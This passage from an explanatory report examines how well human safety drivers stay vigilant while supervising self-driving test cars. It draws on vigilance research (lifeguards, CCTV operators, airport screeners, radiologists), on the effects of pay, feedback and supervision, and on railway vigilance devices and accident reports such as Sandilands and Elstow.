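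*The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a 2025 commentary, claims that lifeguards' detection declines rapidly regardless of experience, with significant drops within 10 minutes even among the highly trained. This fits Sharpe and Smith's results for their intermediate group but not for their experienced one.

Experience also made a difference among people who watch security cameras, but only for those who did specialist surveillance at work. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, had 42 full-time operators watch a 90-minute video for four types of behaviour. The operators as a whole showed no decline. The researchers then tested 31 novices and divided the operators into specialists and generalists according to the surveillance they did at work. The novices and generalists got worse over time, while the specialists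 held steady for an hour and then improved.

If this applies to test cars, years of driving a taxi might be like a generalist's experience, and months with one company's software like a specialist's. A major update could then make a specialist more like a generalist again. However, splitting 42 operators leaves small groups, and the researchers split them after finding no decline in the whole group, which makes a chance result more likely.

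Although their performance held steady, participants detected only half of the target behaviours and gave many false alarms. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, which covers the same 73 people, describes how their attention shifted between engagement and disengagement in patterns that differed from person to person. A group's average can stay level even when its members lapse at different times.

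### Professionals at their own jobs

Laboratory tasks lack the consequences of real work. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found 608 publications on the vigilance decrement in Medline, a medical research database, but only four earlier studies of it in real work. Two of the four were of radar operators. In one, a wartime report, detection fell after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. In the other, researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators.

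Neither result shows whether experts decline less than novices, since Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention no novices in either study. The length of a watch can affect air traffic controllers. According to OGHFA's *Attention and Vigilance*, an aviation training note, controllers detected aircraft faster when they alternated 20 minutes of work with 20 minutes of rest than when both periods lasted an hour, especially at night.

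Airports have a good way to measure detection on the job. Software inserts images of fictional threats into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. A company could stage errors in a test car in much the same way. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) used these records to follow 41 screeners at an international airport for four months. Of these screeners, 22 could work for up to an hour at a time, while the other 19 kept to the usual limit of about 20 minutes.

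The two groups' average hit rates were almost the same, at 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate declined only when screeners inspected many bags per minute. They also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on. Buser and colleagues think the screeners changed how they worked to save effort. If boredom had been the main problem, detection should have fallen most when there were few bags to inspect.

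An earlier airport study, which Buser and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At slower rates, the hit rate stayed level.

Neither study included novices. The screeners in the longer sessions could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the results are weaker evidence about someone who has to keep going for the full hour. Safety drivers in heavy traffic are in a similar position to screeners during a rush because they can't make hazards arrive more slowly.

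In the largest study of professionals, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the decisions of 360 specialists who examined breast X-rays from more than a million women. The share of cancers they detected did not change noticeably over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them over two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They had apparently adopted a stricter criterion for recall.

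A stricter criterion may lead to more missed targets in other settings. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers detected fell by 5%.

These specialists could examine an image for as long as they needed and choose when to take a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this control, together with images that stay on the screen, helps explain why they found no decline. A safety driver has neither advantage, and during a ten-second lapse the test car may hit a stopped van.

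### Driving experience and takeover practice

None of this research compares professional drivers with ordinary ones. The fast takeovers in California's reports can't be compared with those in the simulator studies, because the companies and the researchers timed different things. The professional operators of the Linköping buses often failed to look where they needed to, but no ordinary drivers supervised the same buses.

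Researchers have compared ordinary drivers with different amounts of experience. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people, most of them students, who wore virtual-reality headsets in a driving simulator. About half of the takeovers followed an alert, for instance because of an accident ahead, and the rest were voluntary.

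For the alerted takeovers, Ansar and Farooq measured how long participants took to respond, for example by pulling a trigger behind the steering wheel to take control. The average was 2.63 seconds. Because participants knew what to expect, the researchers multiplied this by 1.35 to estimate the response time to a surprise. They called takeovers within the resulting 3.55 seconds safe and slower ones unsafe. "Safe" refers only to response time, and the researchers excluded takeovers that ended in a crash from this analysis.

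People who had experienced a control transition before were more likely to respond in time, with a hazard ratio of 2.34. At any given moment, those who had not yet responded were 2.34 times as likely to make a safe response as comparable people without that experience. This doesn't mean that 2.34 times as many people responded safely overall. If half of the inexperienced participants responded within the limit, the ratio would imply that about 80% of the experienced ones did (1 − 0.5^2.34).

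Just being familiar with automated vehicles had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Results for years of ordinary driving were contradictory. In one statistical model, people with two to five years' experience responded safely more often, but in another, the same amount of experience was associated with worse performance.

Ansar and Farooq also studied repeated voluntary takeovers. Drivers controlled their speed more smoothly on the second takeover than the first, and more smoothly still on later ones, but their steering was no steadier. Only 14 of these takeovers were a driver's third or later, so the finding of improvement is tentative.

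In *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance*, Muslim, Itoh and colleagues (2021) tested 40 ordinary drivers in a simulator. Half of them had practised automated driving in the previous three months. Each drove four versions of a system that slowed down behind a traffic jam. The versions differed in whether the driver or the car would change lanes. Practice had a statistically significant effect on how long drivers took to respond to the display and the traffic.

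The size of the benefit is hard to judge. Muslim and colleagues divided the drivers by sex, age and practice into groups of only five. Older women with practice had the fastest average, 4.66 seconds, and younger men without practice had the slowest, 10.83 seconds. But these averages came from different versions of the system, and only the faster group had received a request to take over. The drivers were also in no immediate danger, so a slow response could have been deliberate.

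In Ansar and Farooq's data, people who had already experienced a transition could have differed from the others in ways unrelated to practice, such as an interest in cars. But Muslim and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which training or practice affected how people took over, which makes it more plausible that practice itself helps.

### What an alarm drill leaves out

A driver who practises responding to alarms learns what the sound means, where the controls are and which movement to make first. These skills can save time once the alarm sounds, but they do not require watching the car for mistakes.

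Practice with alarms may therefore not help a driver notice an unannounced failure, such as a car that hasn't begun to brake for a stopped van. Ansar and Farooq's result on earlier transitions covers only takeovers that followed an alert, so it can't show whether practice would help drivers notice failures without one.

Drills that always include an alarm might do harm by teaching drivers to wait for one. This is a conjecture, but the crashes on Volvo's test track showed that people don't always act on a limitation they know about.

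A more useful drill would include failures without an alarm. The failures should vary, because a driver who has practised only with late braking may not learn to notice a car drifting towards a cyclist. Some drills should come late in a shift. Ansar and Farooq's sessions lasted about 30 minutes, including questionnaires, so they were too short to show whether practice still helps after hours of supervision.

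### Who stays in the job

Experienced monitors may be better because people who are bad at the work, or can't stand the monotony, tend to leave. In that case, a new recruit wouldn't necessarily improve with more years in the job.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. A company hires 100 drivers, of whom 30 catch 80% of the car's errors and 70 catch 40%, for an average of 52%. A few years later, 24 of the better drivers and 14 of the others still work there. None of them has improved, but the average has risen to about 65%.

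This could explain part of the lifeguards' results. Sharpe and Smith note that lifeguards typically leave the job sooner than people in most professions, so those who have done it for 15 years are unusual. The researchers tested only working lifeguards, at one point in their careers, rather than following them from the start. The camera specialists may also have chosen or received their jobs because they were good at watching.

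A company benefits from keeping good monitors whether or not the job made them good, but it can't promise that training will make everyone else as good. Selecting people by how well they monitor may help more. At the airport, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as did, together, time on task, workload, time of day and days since the study began. Buser and colleagues also cite research in which people's vigilance or working memory predicted how well they searched images.

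To separate selection from learning, a company could test recruits when it hires them and again after a year, and keep the first scores of those who leave. If the drivers who stayed had started with scores no better than those of the drivers who left, but improved later, experience would be the more likely explanation. To learn whether experience had also slowed the decline in performance during a shift, the company would have to run each test at the beginning and end of a shift.

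### Working safety drivers over a full shift

None of the studies of lifeguards, camera operators, screeners or simulator drivers tracked working safety drivers over a full shift. None of the four real-world studies that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted involved drivers. The closest evidence is probably the comparison of the Linköping operators' glances early and late in a shift. The researchers staged no failures, so the comparison can't show whether the operators would have caught fewer of the bus's errors by the end of the shift.

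## Pay, feedback and accountability

An employer decides how test drivers are paid, what feedback they get on their mistakes and who checks their work. If monitoring declines because drivers gradually stop trying, these decisions should slow the decline. If it declines because a mental resource runs out, these decisions should at most improve performance throughout the watch, without making the decline less steep.

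### Paying for performance

In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016), participants watched photographs of cities and mountains fade into one another every 0.8 seconds for ten minutes. They had to press a button for each city but not for mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures. Everyone began with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. In the other, all $18 depended on their response to a single mountain with a green outline. Participants expected it at a random moment, but it always appeared after ten minutes.

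Both versions led to better overall performance than an unpaid group showed in the team's earlier study, but they affected the decline differently. The table shows the average change in sensitivity (d′) per minute in groups of 17 or 18 people, separated by whether they had already done one run of the task.

| Stakes | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | Not tested |
| 25 cents per mistake | −0.08 | −0.07 |
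| $18 on one picture | −0.11 in one group, −0.03 in another | −0.01, 0.00 and +0.02 in three groups |

Sensitivity that falls by 0.08 a minute drops by 0.8 in ten minutes. In the earlier example, a drop of 0.6 cut the share of errors a driver caught from 90% to 75%.

Esterman and colleagues attribute the difference to how much money participants still had to lose. When each mountain was worth 25 cents, the amount left at stake shrank every minute, so daydreaming became relatively more attractive. The full $18 stayed at stake when it all depended on one picture, until that picture appeared. They take the result as evidence against a pure resource explanation, though practice also seems to matter, since one group that began with the $18 version declined as steeply as people who earned nothing.

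A safety driver's position resembles the $18 version, because a crash could happen at any moment and the driver could lose their job over it. But the students knew the marked picture would come during a short task, whereas a driver may go months without meeting a dangerous error, which makes the threat much less immediate.

Small, frequent payments can also have a large effect on the overall level of performance. In *Not all benefits are equal*, Chidharom, Vogel and Rosenberg (2026) gave 30 people a similar task for 35 minutes and changed the stakes about every 38 seconds. When nothing was at stake, participants pressed on 32.7% of the trials where they should have held back. They did so on 17.8% when holding back earned 20 cents, 21.4% when a mistake cost 20 cents, and 14.8% when both applied. Participants may have saved their effort for the periods when money was at stake, which someone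 can't do if every minute of a shift counts.

One experiment found no statistically significant difference between reward alone and penalty alone. *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making* reports an advantage for losses in ten-minute vigilance runs with 30 students. These two experiments give employers no clear guidance on whether to use bonuses or fines.

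Pay helped less in a longer, duller task. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, put US National Guard trainees in soundproof booths to watch a ring of red lamps light up in turn. Twelve times an hour, a lamp failed to light. Twenty trainees earned 20 cents for each failure they caught and lost 20 cents for each one they missed, while another 20 worked without a bonus. The bonus group did better only for the first 20 minutes of an hour-long session. In a second, 90-minute session without bonuses, the same group started level with the other and then did worse. A company that introduces a bonus and later withdraws it might therefore end up with less attentive drivers than it started with.

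A cash offer can also fail from the start. In an experiment lasting about half an hour, researchers offered some students $10 if they kept their average reaction time below 300 milliseconds. These students were no faster than those who had the same target without the money, and they slowed down just as much. The target may have been too hard, since the average reaction time was about 360 milliseconds and most students probably couldn't have earned the $10.

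People seem able to make an extra effort late in a watch. Esterman and colleagues describe an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which performance fell over two hours, then recovered when the researchers introduced an incentive. *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra* likewise found that money improved accuracy and speed and reduced missed responses only once vigilance was already low. Knowing when the work will end can also help. When Bergum and Lehr told trainees how long a 135-minute watch would last and let them keep their wristwatches, detections rose by 18% between the fourth and the last of five periods. These results don't show that people could have sustained the extra effort from the start.

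### Feedback on hits and misses

Monitors may not notice that they are getting worse, and showing them their results can correct this. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had 595 students watch characters flash up about once a second and press a key only for a zero. After each of the five blocks in the nine-minute task, half the students saw an accuracy score (hit rate minus false alarm rate), and the other half saw only that the block had ended. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without the score and by 0.03 with it.

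A second experiment, with 99 students, lasted twice as long. Performance declined in both groups, but less in the group with feedback. A third, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from feedback. Those students did better on reasoning tests, and when the researchers combined the data, feedback helped low scorers most and high scorers hardly at all. Reasoning ability is only a tentative explanation for the different results, because the researchers hadn't planned this analysis and the third experiment also took place in a different setting.

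Students in the third experiment reported the same motivation with and without feedback. Robison and colleagues think feedback is more likely to work by showing people that their performance has slipped, so that they can put the effort back in, than by making them care more. They also describe an experiment by Teo and colleagues in which soldiers practised spotting improvised explosive devices with feedback. The soldiers later did better than others on a test without feedback, although their performance still declined during the test.

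Older results are mixed too. Bergum and Lehr lit a green lamp for each hit and a red one for each miss, and found no significant improvement over an hour.

A safety driver gets very little feedback of this kind. The students got a score every minute and a half, covering 15 targets. A driver whose car needs help once every 150 miles would have to supervise it for about 37 hours at 60 mph to encounter 15 errors. Even then, the score would leave out any misses that had no consequences and that nobody found in the recordings.

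### Planting errors on purpose

Airport X-ray software inserts fictional threats into baggage images, so screeners have something to find even on days when no passenger packs a weapon. It can also give them immediate feedback on whether they caught each one. A company that staged errors in its test cars to measure detection could use the same errors to give its drivers feedback.

The staged errors would have to look like real ones. Bergum and Lehr added 6 or 12 false signals an hour, which trainees could easily tell apart from the real ones, and had the trainees respond to both. The trainees did not get better at detecting the real signals. An occasional beep that the driver must acknowledge might not help either.

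Staged errors are much harder to make safe on a road than at an airport, where a fictional knife can't hurt anyone. Suppose a fleet's 200 drivers face a total of 1,000 staged errors a day and miss 20% of them, and the backup system that should then step in fails once in 10,000 times. The driver and the backup would both fail in one test out of 50,000, or about once every 50 days. Most staged errors should therefore be ones that are harmless even if nobody reacts, such as drifting 20 centimetres within the lane when the next lane is empty. The car would also need to cancel a test if a real hazard appeared.

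Drivers would need to respond to every error as if it were real. A screener who guesses that a knife is only a test loses nothing by reporting it, but a safety driver who suspects a test might wait to see what happens, like the drivers on Volvo's test track who expected the car to deal with the obstacle. The company should give the driver the result while the event is still fresh in memory, either as a short sound or at the next stop, so that the driver doesn't have to read text while supervising.

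### Supervisors and video reviews

Supervision improved the army trainees' performance more than money did. Bergum and Lehr told 20 of them that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would visit during a 135-minute watch. Each trainee had about four visits, and the visitor pointed out any signal the trainee missed. This group detected more signals than an unsupervised group in every period, but its performance still declined between the first period and the second. The visitor's rank made no significant difference.

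Besides adding pressure, the visits broke up the monotony and provided feedback. An alert trainee could also have worked out that a visit meant a signal was coming, because visitors entered between signals and stayed until at least one had occurred. This could have helped with at least four of the 27 or so signals, but it probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

Random video review is the nearest equivalent in a test car. How well it deters drivers depends on how likely they think a check is, so a camera soon loses its effect if almost nobody watches the recordings, as at Uber. If a driver uses a phone in all 20 shifts of a month and each shift has a 1% chance of review, the company has an 18% chance of catching the driver that month. With a 10% chance per shift, this rises to 88%. Reviewing a few still images from many shifts would therefore deter drivers more than watching a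 few shifts in full.

Deterrence works only on what drivers choose to do, such as using a phone, and they don't choose to doze off. The Google employees who fell asleep in 2012 and 2013 knew that the company was monitoring them. Much mind wandering is also involuntary. In experiments that asked students whether they had let their thoughts drift on purpose, unintentional mind wandering increased faster over the session than intentional mind wandering.

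Penalties for fatigue can encourage tired drivers to keep working. If drivers lose an hour's pay and get a bad mark for reporting fatigue and stopping, but usually face no consequences for carrying on, many will carry on and some will learn to look awake for the camera. A company can punish phone use severely and still pay drivers in full when they stop because they are tired. Keeping fatigue reports out of appraisals, as Waymo's framework recommends, also gives drivers less reason to hide their fatigue.

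### Incentives that pull the wrong way

Appraising drivers by mileage rewards them for staying on the road. At 30 mph, a driver who takes an extra 15-minute break covers 7.5 fewer miles, or 5% of a 150-mile daily target. If only automated miles count, taking over early also lowers the driver's total.

Punishing only crashes makes the penalty depend mostly on luck. In the earlier example, a car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and one missed error in five leads to a crash. At 20,000 miles a year, a driver who misses 30% of errors would crash about once in eight years, and one who misses 5% about once in 50. Most inattentive drivers would leave the job without a crash, believing that looking away is safe.

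Rewards and penalties also shift the criterion for taking over. If p is the chance that the car is making an error, a driver who cares only about the money should take over when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

where M is how much more the driver loses by missing an error than by catching it, and F is the cost of a needless takeover. If M is $100 and F is $1, the driver should act on a suspicion of just 1%. If the company raises F to $25, because early takeovers spoil its data, the driver should wait until the chance reaches 20%. With no charge for false alarms, as in the army experiment, the best policy is to take over constantly.

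Paying a bounty for each real error a driver catches is also a problem because a week with few takeovers could mean good software or an inattentive driver, and the employer can't tell which. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an economic model of law enforcement, considers a similar case, in which an authority sees how many offenders its agent detects but not how hard the agent looks or how many offences occur. Different levels of effort can then produce the same count, and unless the agent is strongly motivated to curb crime, the authority can get only the lowest of them. The parallel is partial, because watching a car doesn't reduce its errors the way policing deters crime.

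### What a wage can do over eight hours

Safety drivers on a fixed wage earn the same whether they watch carefully or stare blankly through the windscreen, so their motivation to watch comes from other sources, such as conscience, fear of injury and the risk of dismissal.

Staged errors would let a company pay for detection instead, because the company would know how many errors there were. But the results would be noisy. Suppose a driver meets 25 staged errors a week and earns a bonus for catching at least 23. A driver who catches 90% in the long run would miss the bonus in almost half of all weeks, while one who catches 80% would earn it about one week in ten. Paying monthly would be fairer but would delay the reward. The bonus would also have to account for false alarms.

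The experiments provide little evidence of how such a bonus would work late in a shift. The experiment that most clearly showed money preventing a decline lasted ten minutes, and an eight-hour shift is 48 times as long. In the army experiment, the benefit of pay had disappeared after 20 minutes. The Hopstaken result suggests that a new incentive can revive attention after two hours, but not that it would do so again in the fourth and seventh hours.

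A good wage can still help a company choose among more applicants and keep the better monitors for longer. It also makes the job worth protecting, which gives drivers a reason to sleep properly and leave their phones alone. But drivers earn most of the day's pay simply by being there, and they are paid the same for the minute when the car fails to brake as for any other.

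## What train drivers' vigilance devices show

Railways have employed trained, closely regulated drivers for well over a century, but they don't assume that these drivers will stay alert. Engineers first put devices in the cab to check on the driver and later built systems that can stop a train without the driver's help. Accident reports show what these devices miss.

### Checking that the driver is awake

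The simplest device is the dead-man's pedal, a spring-loaded pedal or handle that the driver must keep pressed. If the driver releases it, the brakes come on. This protects passengers if the driver collapses or leaves the controls. But resting a foot on a pedal takes no thought, and an unconscious driver's leg can be heavy enough to hold it down.

A timed vigilance device also requires the driver to respond. If the driver hasn't used the controls for a set time, often about a minute, a buzzer sounds. If the driver doesn't then release the pedal and press it again within a few seconds, the brakes come on. On many trains, normal use of the controls restarts the timer, so the buzzer mostly sounds on stretches where the driver has little to do.

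The timer limits how short a lapse the device can catch. Suppose the buzzer sounds every 60 seconds and the brakes come on 5 seconds later if the driver doesn't respond. The table shows what happens if a lapse starts at a random moment and the driver can't respond until it ends.

| Length of lapse | Chance that the buzzer sounds during it | Chance that the brakes come on before it ends |
|---|---|---|
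| 5 seconds | 8% | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 17% | 8% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 42% |
| 49 seconds | 82% | 73% |
| 65 seconds | 100% | 100% |

These figures apply to a driver who is asleep or unconscious. A driver looking at a phone would hear the buzzer and could press the pedal without looking up. A shorter interval would catch more brief lapses, but drivers would respond so often that they might start doing so without thinking.

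### The Sandilands derailment

On November 9, 2016, a tram overturned on a sharp bend at Sandilands in Croydon, south London. According to The Railway Magazine's *RAIB report outlines Croydon tram operator’s safety failings*, it entered the bend at 73 km/h, where the limit was 20 km/h, and the crash killed seven passengers and injured 61. The sideways force needed to follow a bend rises with the square of the speed, so the tram needed about 13 times as much force as at the limit.

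The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) concluded in *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* that the driver had probably lost awareness for a time on a stretch where he had little to do, possibly because of a microsleep linked to fatigue. The Railway Magazine treats the microsleep as probable and places it in the 49 seconds the tram took to pass through three tunnels in the dark. At 73 km/h, a tram covers about a kilometre in that time.

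The tram had a dead-man safety device, but it didn't stop the tram, presumably because the driver's hand kept enough force on the control. In a letter for the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, Stewart (2020) noted that tram devices of this kind "do not necessarily detect an inattentive driver".

A timed device might have helped. If the lapse lasted all 49 seconds, the buzzer in the example above would have had an 82% chance of sounding during it. If the buzzer didn't rouse the driver, the brakes would have needed almost 10 seconds to slow the tram from 73 to 20 km/h, at an assumed 1.5 metres per second squared. The chance of the tram slowing to that speed in time would have been about 57%, or lower if the lapse was shorter.

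Investigators have found the same weakness on other tramways. In Melbourne, a tram entered a road junction with nobody actively controlling it, after its driver probably had a microsleep. Investigators judged the tram's driver-incapacitation system ineffective against such lapses (Victorian Government, 2023). In Manchester in 2019, a tram ran through a platform and past a stop signal at about 9 mph, into the path of another tram, whose driver managed to stop. RAIB (2020) attributed the overrun to a medical event or a loss of focus, which the driver's safety device did not detect.

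The Manchester driver had been in similar incidents before, and RAIB found that the operator had not dealt with them adequately. Similarly, Uber had recordings that could have revealed its test driver's behaviour in Tempe, but rarely checked them. Railways are much more heavily regulated than test fleets were in 2018, but that didn't ensure that the Manchester operator would act on the warning signs.

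### Cancelling a warning without reading the signal

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) does more than a vigilance device because it alerts the driver to a particular signal. According to The Nightly's *Bedford train crash*, magnets on the track trigger the system, and the driver has to acknowledge a horn to prevent emergency braking.

A train normally passes over the magnets shortly before it reaches the signal. If the signal is green, a bell or chime sounds and the driver doesn't have to do anything. If it is yellow or red, the horn sounds and the driver has a couple of seconds to press a button. A display in the cab then reminds the driver that they acknowledged a warning. Pressing the button also prevents the automatic braking, so the driver is then responsible for slowing the train.

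The driver is supposed to read the signal as well as press the button, but the system enforces only the button press. The same horn sounds for a yellow signal, which tells the driver to prepare to stop at the next one, and for a red signal, which tells the driver to stop. On a busy line, drivers hear the horn often, and the next signal frequently clears before they reach it. If it clears 99 times out of 100, a driver gets a lot of practice at pressing the button and carrying on.

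This seems to have happened near Didcot in August 2007, when a train passed a red signal. RAIB (2008) traced the error to the previous signal, which was yellow. The driver expected it to change to a less restrictive aspect and had lost focus on the task. He cancelled two warnings in quick succession without checking the signal, and so kept driving with a mistaken idea of what lay ahead.

A record of the driver's button presses would have made him look attentive. A driver who acknowledges every horn has a perfect hit rate for horns, but that doesn't show how well he tells a red signal from a yellow one. The driver monitoring system that Uber introduced after the Tempe crash has a similar limitation, because a driver can stop the chime by looking up, without understanding what the car is about to do.

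A driver can also be distracted as the train nears a warning. In October 2018, a train driver approaching Sandy, north of London, felt unwell and was reaching into his bag for medication as he neared the warning equipment for a temporary speed limit. The limit was 20 mph because a track component had cracked. RAIB (2019) found that the train went through the restricted section at about 121 mph.

### The collision near Elstow

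On June 19, 2026, a passenger train hit the back of another near Elstow, south of Bedford, killing the driver of the moving train and injuring more than 160 people. The train in front had stopped because of a fault in its AWS, according to Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026). A warning had sounded in the stopped train's cab although the signal was green, according to Turner's *RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning* (2026).

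The signal behind the stationary train turned red to protect it. Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* gives RAIB's preliminary findings about the second train, which passed the red signal at about 58 mph while accelerating. Its driver first braked at about 76 mph, some 10 seconds before the collision. Turner says the driver had acknowledged an automatic warning, and the train then kept accelerating until the stationary train came into view.

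One train had therefore stopped because of a false warning, and according to Turner, another failed to stop after a genuine one. False warnings can make drivers less likely to heed genuine ones, but no published finding shows that this happened at Elstow. RAIB is still investigating why the train passed the signal, so the collision isn't yet evidence that the driver was inattentive or acknowledged the warning out of habit.

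### Counting the signals that drivers miss

A "signal passed at danger", or SPAD, occurs when a train passes a stop signal without authority. There were 306 in the 2024/25 report from the industry's safety body, up 6% on the year before, according to *ORR, RAIB, RSSB ANNUAL HEALTH AND SAFETY REPORTS 2024/25*, a summary by the trade union RMT. The rail regulator, ORR, has also expressed concern about the rising number.

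The count of signals passed at danger (SPADs) includes drivers' misses, which disengagement reports do not, because railway equipment can detect a train passing a red signal even when nothing else happens. ORR's *Rail safety 2024-25* therefore reports SPADs separately from train accidents.

Working out how often drivers pass red signals also requires knowing how many they approach. Suppose British drivers approached a million a year, an invented figure that is probably low for a national network. They would then have passed about one in 3,300. The best group in Greenlee's second experiment missed about one in eight hazards (12%) in the first ten minutes. Professionals can evidently be very reliable when they know what to look for and get a warning beforehand. But train drivers usually get at least one yellow signal and one horn before a red signal, whereas a safety driver may get no warning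 before the car makes a mistake.

The total number of SPADs can't show how many result from inattention, because a driver may see the signal and brake too late, or the wheels may slide. In October 2024, a train in Wales ran past its stopping point and hit another near Talerddig. RAIB's *Report 08/2026* (2026) lists poor grip between the wheels and the rails among the causes, and an attentive driver can't always prevent a slide.

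In a survey that RMT cites, 47% of respondents said they struggled to stay awake at least once a week. The summary doesn't give the number of train drivers among them or explain how they were chosen, so the figure can't be taken as a rate of lapses among drivers. The survey does suggest that many rail workers are tired at work despite regulated hours and professional standards.

### Stopping the train whatever the driver does

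Because a driver can acknowledge a warning and still do nothing, railways moved towards automatic train protection. A full system tracks the train's speed and its distance from the next point where it must stop, and works out the highest speed from which it could still stop in time:

v = √(2 × b × d)

Here v is the speed, b is the braking rate and d is the distance left. With a braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train 1,000 metres from a red signal can travel at up to 84 mph. At 500 metres the limit is 59 mph, and at 100 metres it is 26 mph. If the train exceeds the limit, the system warns the driver and then applies the brakes. Pressing a button doesn't cancel the limit. Simpler versions check the speed only at fixed points or brake the train once it has passed a red signal.

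RAIB's figures for Elstow imply that even a simpler system, one that braked automatically at the red signal, would have stopped the train more than 200 metres short of the collision. The train slowed from 76 to 50 mph in about 10 seconds, an average of 1.16 metres per second squared. If it had braked at that rate from the signal, which it passed at 58 mph, it would have stopped in about 290 metres. The collision was at least about 520 metres past the signal. Speeding up to 76 mph took about 240 metres even at 1 metre per second squared, which is very strong acceleration for a train, and the train then braked for another 280.

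Hundreds of trains pass red signals in a year, but few crash as a result. Ellie Burrows of Network Rail, which runs the track, called accidents like Elstow "extremely rare" in a statement quoted by Railnews. Automatic braking is part of the reason, but engineers also leave a safety margin beyond many signals, and the track beyond a red signal is often empty for long enough to avoid a collision.

After Sandilands, RAIB recommended a device that slows trams at junctions and tight bends if the driver doesn't, according to The Railway Magazine's *In January's issue RAIB report outlines Croydon tram operator's safety failings*. ORR later reported that every British tram network had either fitted equipment to control speed and detect a loss of vigilance, or given a date for doing so. A speed limiter would have slowed the tram at Sandilands to a safe speed whether the driver was asleep, distracted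 or lost in thought.

### When the protection fails

Automatic protection can also fail, and safety then depends on people again. In 2026, a Spanish high-speed train ran into the back of another near Urda, south of Madrid, killing at least 69 people. Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) reports that a fault in LZB, the line's automatic protection system, had forced trains to operate under different conditions. The trains collided 22 minutes after the fault began.

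Spain's accident investigators described a chain of faults, instructions and actions, whereas the transport minister had blamed a single human error. The investigators' report is preliminary, and they have ruled nothing out. They are examining the equipment and what the control room and the drivers said to each other.

According to Sur in English's *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026), the control room reportedly gave another driver on the same line an incorrect order to resume normal service. The driver spotted the mistake and insisted on going more slowly, which may have prevented further danger.

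Bainbridge's irony applies to protection systems too, since drivers and controllers get little practice at running trains without them. Even with a system that stops trains automatically, railways therefore still need people who can recognise a bad instruction.

### Applying the railway's answer to a test car

The railway evidence suggests that training, pay and regulation are not enough to prevent lapses. The Sandilands driver was controlling the tram himself, so he had more to do than someone supervising automation, yet he seems to have lost awareness. But accident reports, like the Tempe investigation, can't show how often professionals lapse or whether less experienced people would do worse.

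The devices themselves would be hard to adapt to a test car. A train at 76 mph needs about 500 metres and half a minute to stop at the Elstow braking rate, so railways have to warn drivers well in advance. In the stopped-van example, a safety driver has 1.9 seconds to respond. A timer that checked for a response once a minute would almost certainly miss a lapse that short, and one that checked every second would make the job impossible.

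Like the dead-man's pedal, a check that drivers have their hands on the wheel can detect someone who has let go. But most of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track while required to keep their hands on the wheel were holding it shortly before impact. A better check would require a response that depends on what is happening on the road, as the Japanese practice of pointing at a signal and calling it out requires a train driver to look at it.

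Automatic train protection is the hardest part to copy in a test car. A railway can define the danger in advance, because a red signal always means stop and the train can't leave its track. If developers had a complete and reliable way to detect a test car's driving errors, they could use it to prevent those errors.

A separate emergency brake could still catch some errors. It might stop the car for a large, stationary object straight ahead, and it could act later than a train's system because a car braking hard from 50 km/h needs only about 14 metres to stop. It should have its own sensors and software, so that whatever hides an obstacle from the main system doesn't also hide it from the brake. The developer would also have to limit false alarms, since a needless emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision.

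Such a brake would protect against lapses in the simplest cases. The safety driver would still need to pay attention to catch the others, such as when the car misreads a police officer's gesture or starts to turn across a cyclist's path. These remaining errors would be fewer, and harder to recognise than the simple ones.

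## Commentary, hazard call-outs and other added tasks

Some researchers and companies propose giving people who monitor self-driving vehicles relevant work during quiet stretches, so that their attention has less chance to drift. A task that requires watching the road could do more than the vigilance buzzer used in trains, because answering the buzzer shows only that the driver can press a pedal.

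This idea fits the underload explanation of the vigilance decrement, whereas resource theory predicts that extra work will make attention fail faster.

### Tasks about the road and tasks that only stimulate

Some added tasks direct attention to the road. In commentary driving, the driver keeps describing what they can see, what might happen next and what they intend to do about it. A hazard call-out is shorter. For example, the driver says "cyclist, left" when a cyclist comes into view. A safety driver can also rate the car's choices, for instance whether it left enough room when passing a parked van.

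Other tasks, such as quizzes and small talk, mainly stimulate the driver and may keep them awake. But a driver can answer questions correctly without noticing that the car is drifting towards a cyclist, so a good quiz score gives an employer little evidence that the driver is watching the road.

### Waymo's interactive tasks

In Waymo's framework, specialists start some tasks themselves. Favaro and colleagues list commenting aloud on the drive, labelling objects or behaviour, and rating how well the car is driving. Specialists get no prompts while doing such tasks. After a gap in activity, measured in time or distance, the system plays an audible prompt, such as a question about current driving conditions that the specialist answers by pressing a particular button on the steering wheel.

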